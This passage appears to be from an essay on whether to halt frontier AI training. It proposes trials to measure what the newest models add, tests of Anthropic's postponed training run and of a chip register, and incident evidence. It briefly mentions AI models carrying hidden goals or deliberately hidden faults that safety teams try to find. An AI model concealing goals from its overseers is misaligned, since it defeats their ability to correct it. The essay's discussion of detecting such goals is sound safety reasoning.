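Researchers could first measure how much the newest models add by giving some companies and medical laboratories the latest model and others a two-year-old one, then comparing their results after a year. If the groups did about equally well, freezing training would sacrifice little for a while. If the newest models led to many more promising treatments, a delay would sacrifice more than most supporters of a halt assume.

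A similar trial would test whether safety researchers need better models. Some teams would use only older AI tools, and others the newest, to look for faults deliberately hidden in a model. If the teams with older tools found nearly as many faults, a complete halt would not slow safety work much. If they found far fewer, continuing development under supervision would look better than halting it completely.

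Anthropic's postponed training run is a small test of the overhang. If the resulting model improves on the last one by no more than usual, the delay probably caused little build-up. If it improves much more, longer pauses will need to be ended more carefully. Governments could also test a domestic chip register for two years, with a court reviewing every use of the data. Repeated use against journalists or political opponents would strongly suggest that a larger system would be abused too.

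Evidence about the danger itself would matter most. If serious incidents became rarer as models grew more capable, and independent teams could reliably find hidden goals in those models, the remaining risk might be too small to justify a long halt. If incidents kept getting worse and new safety methods failed on each new generation of models, a halt would be reasonable even if it caused a deep recession.
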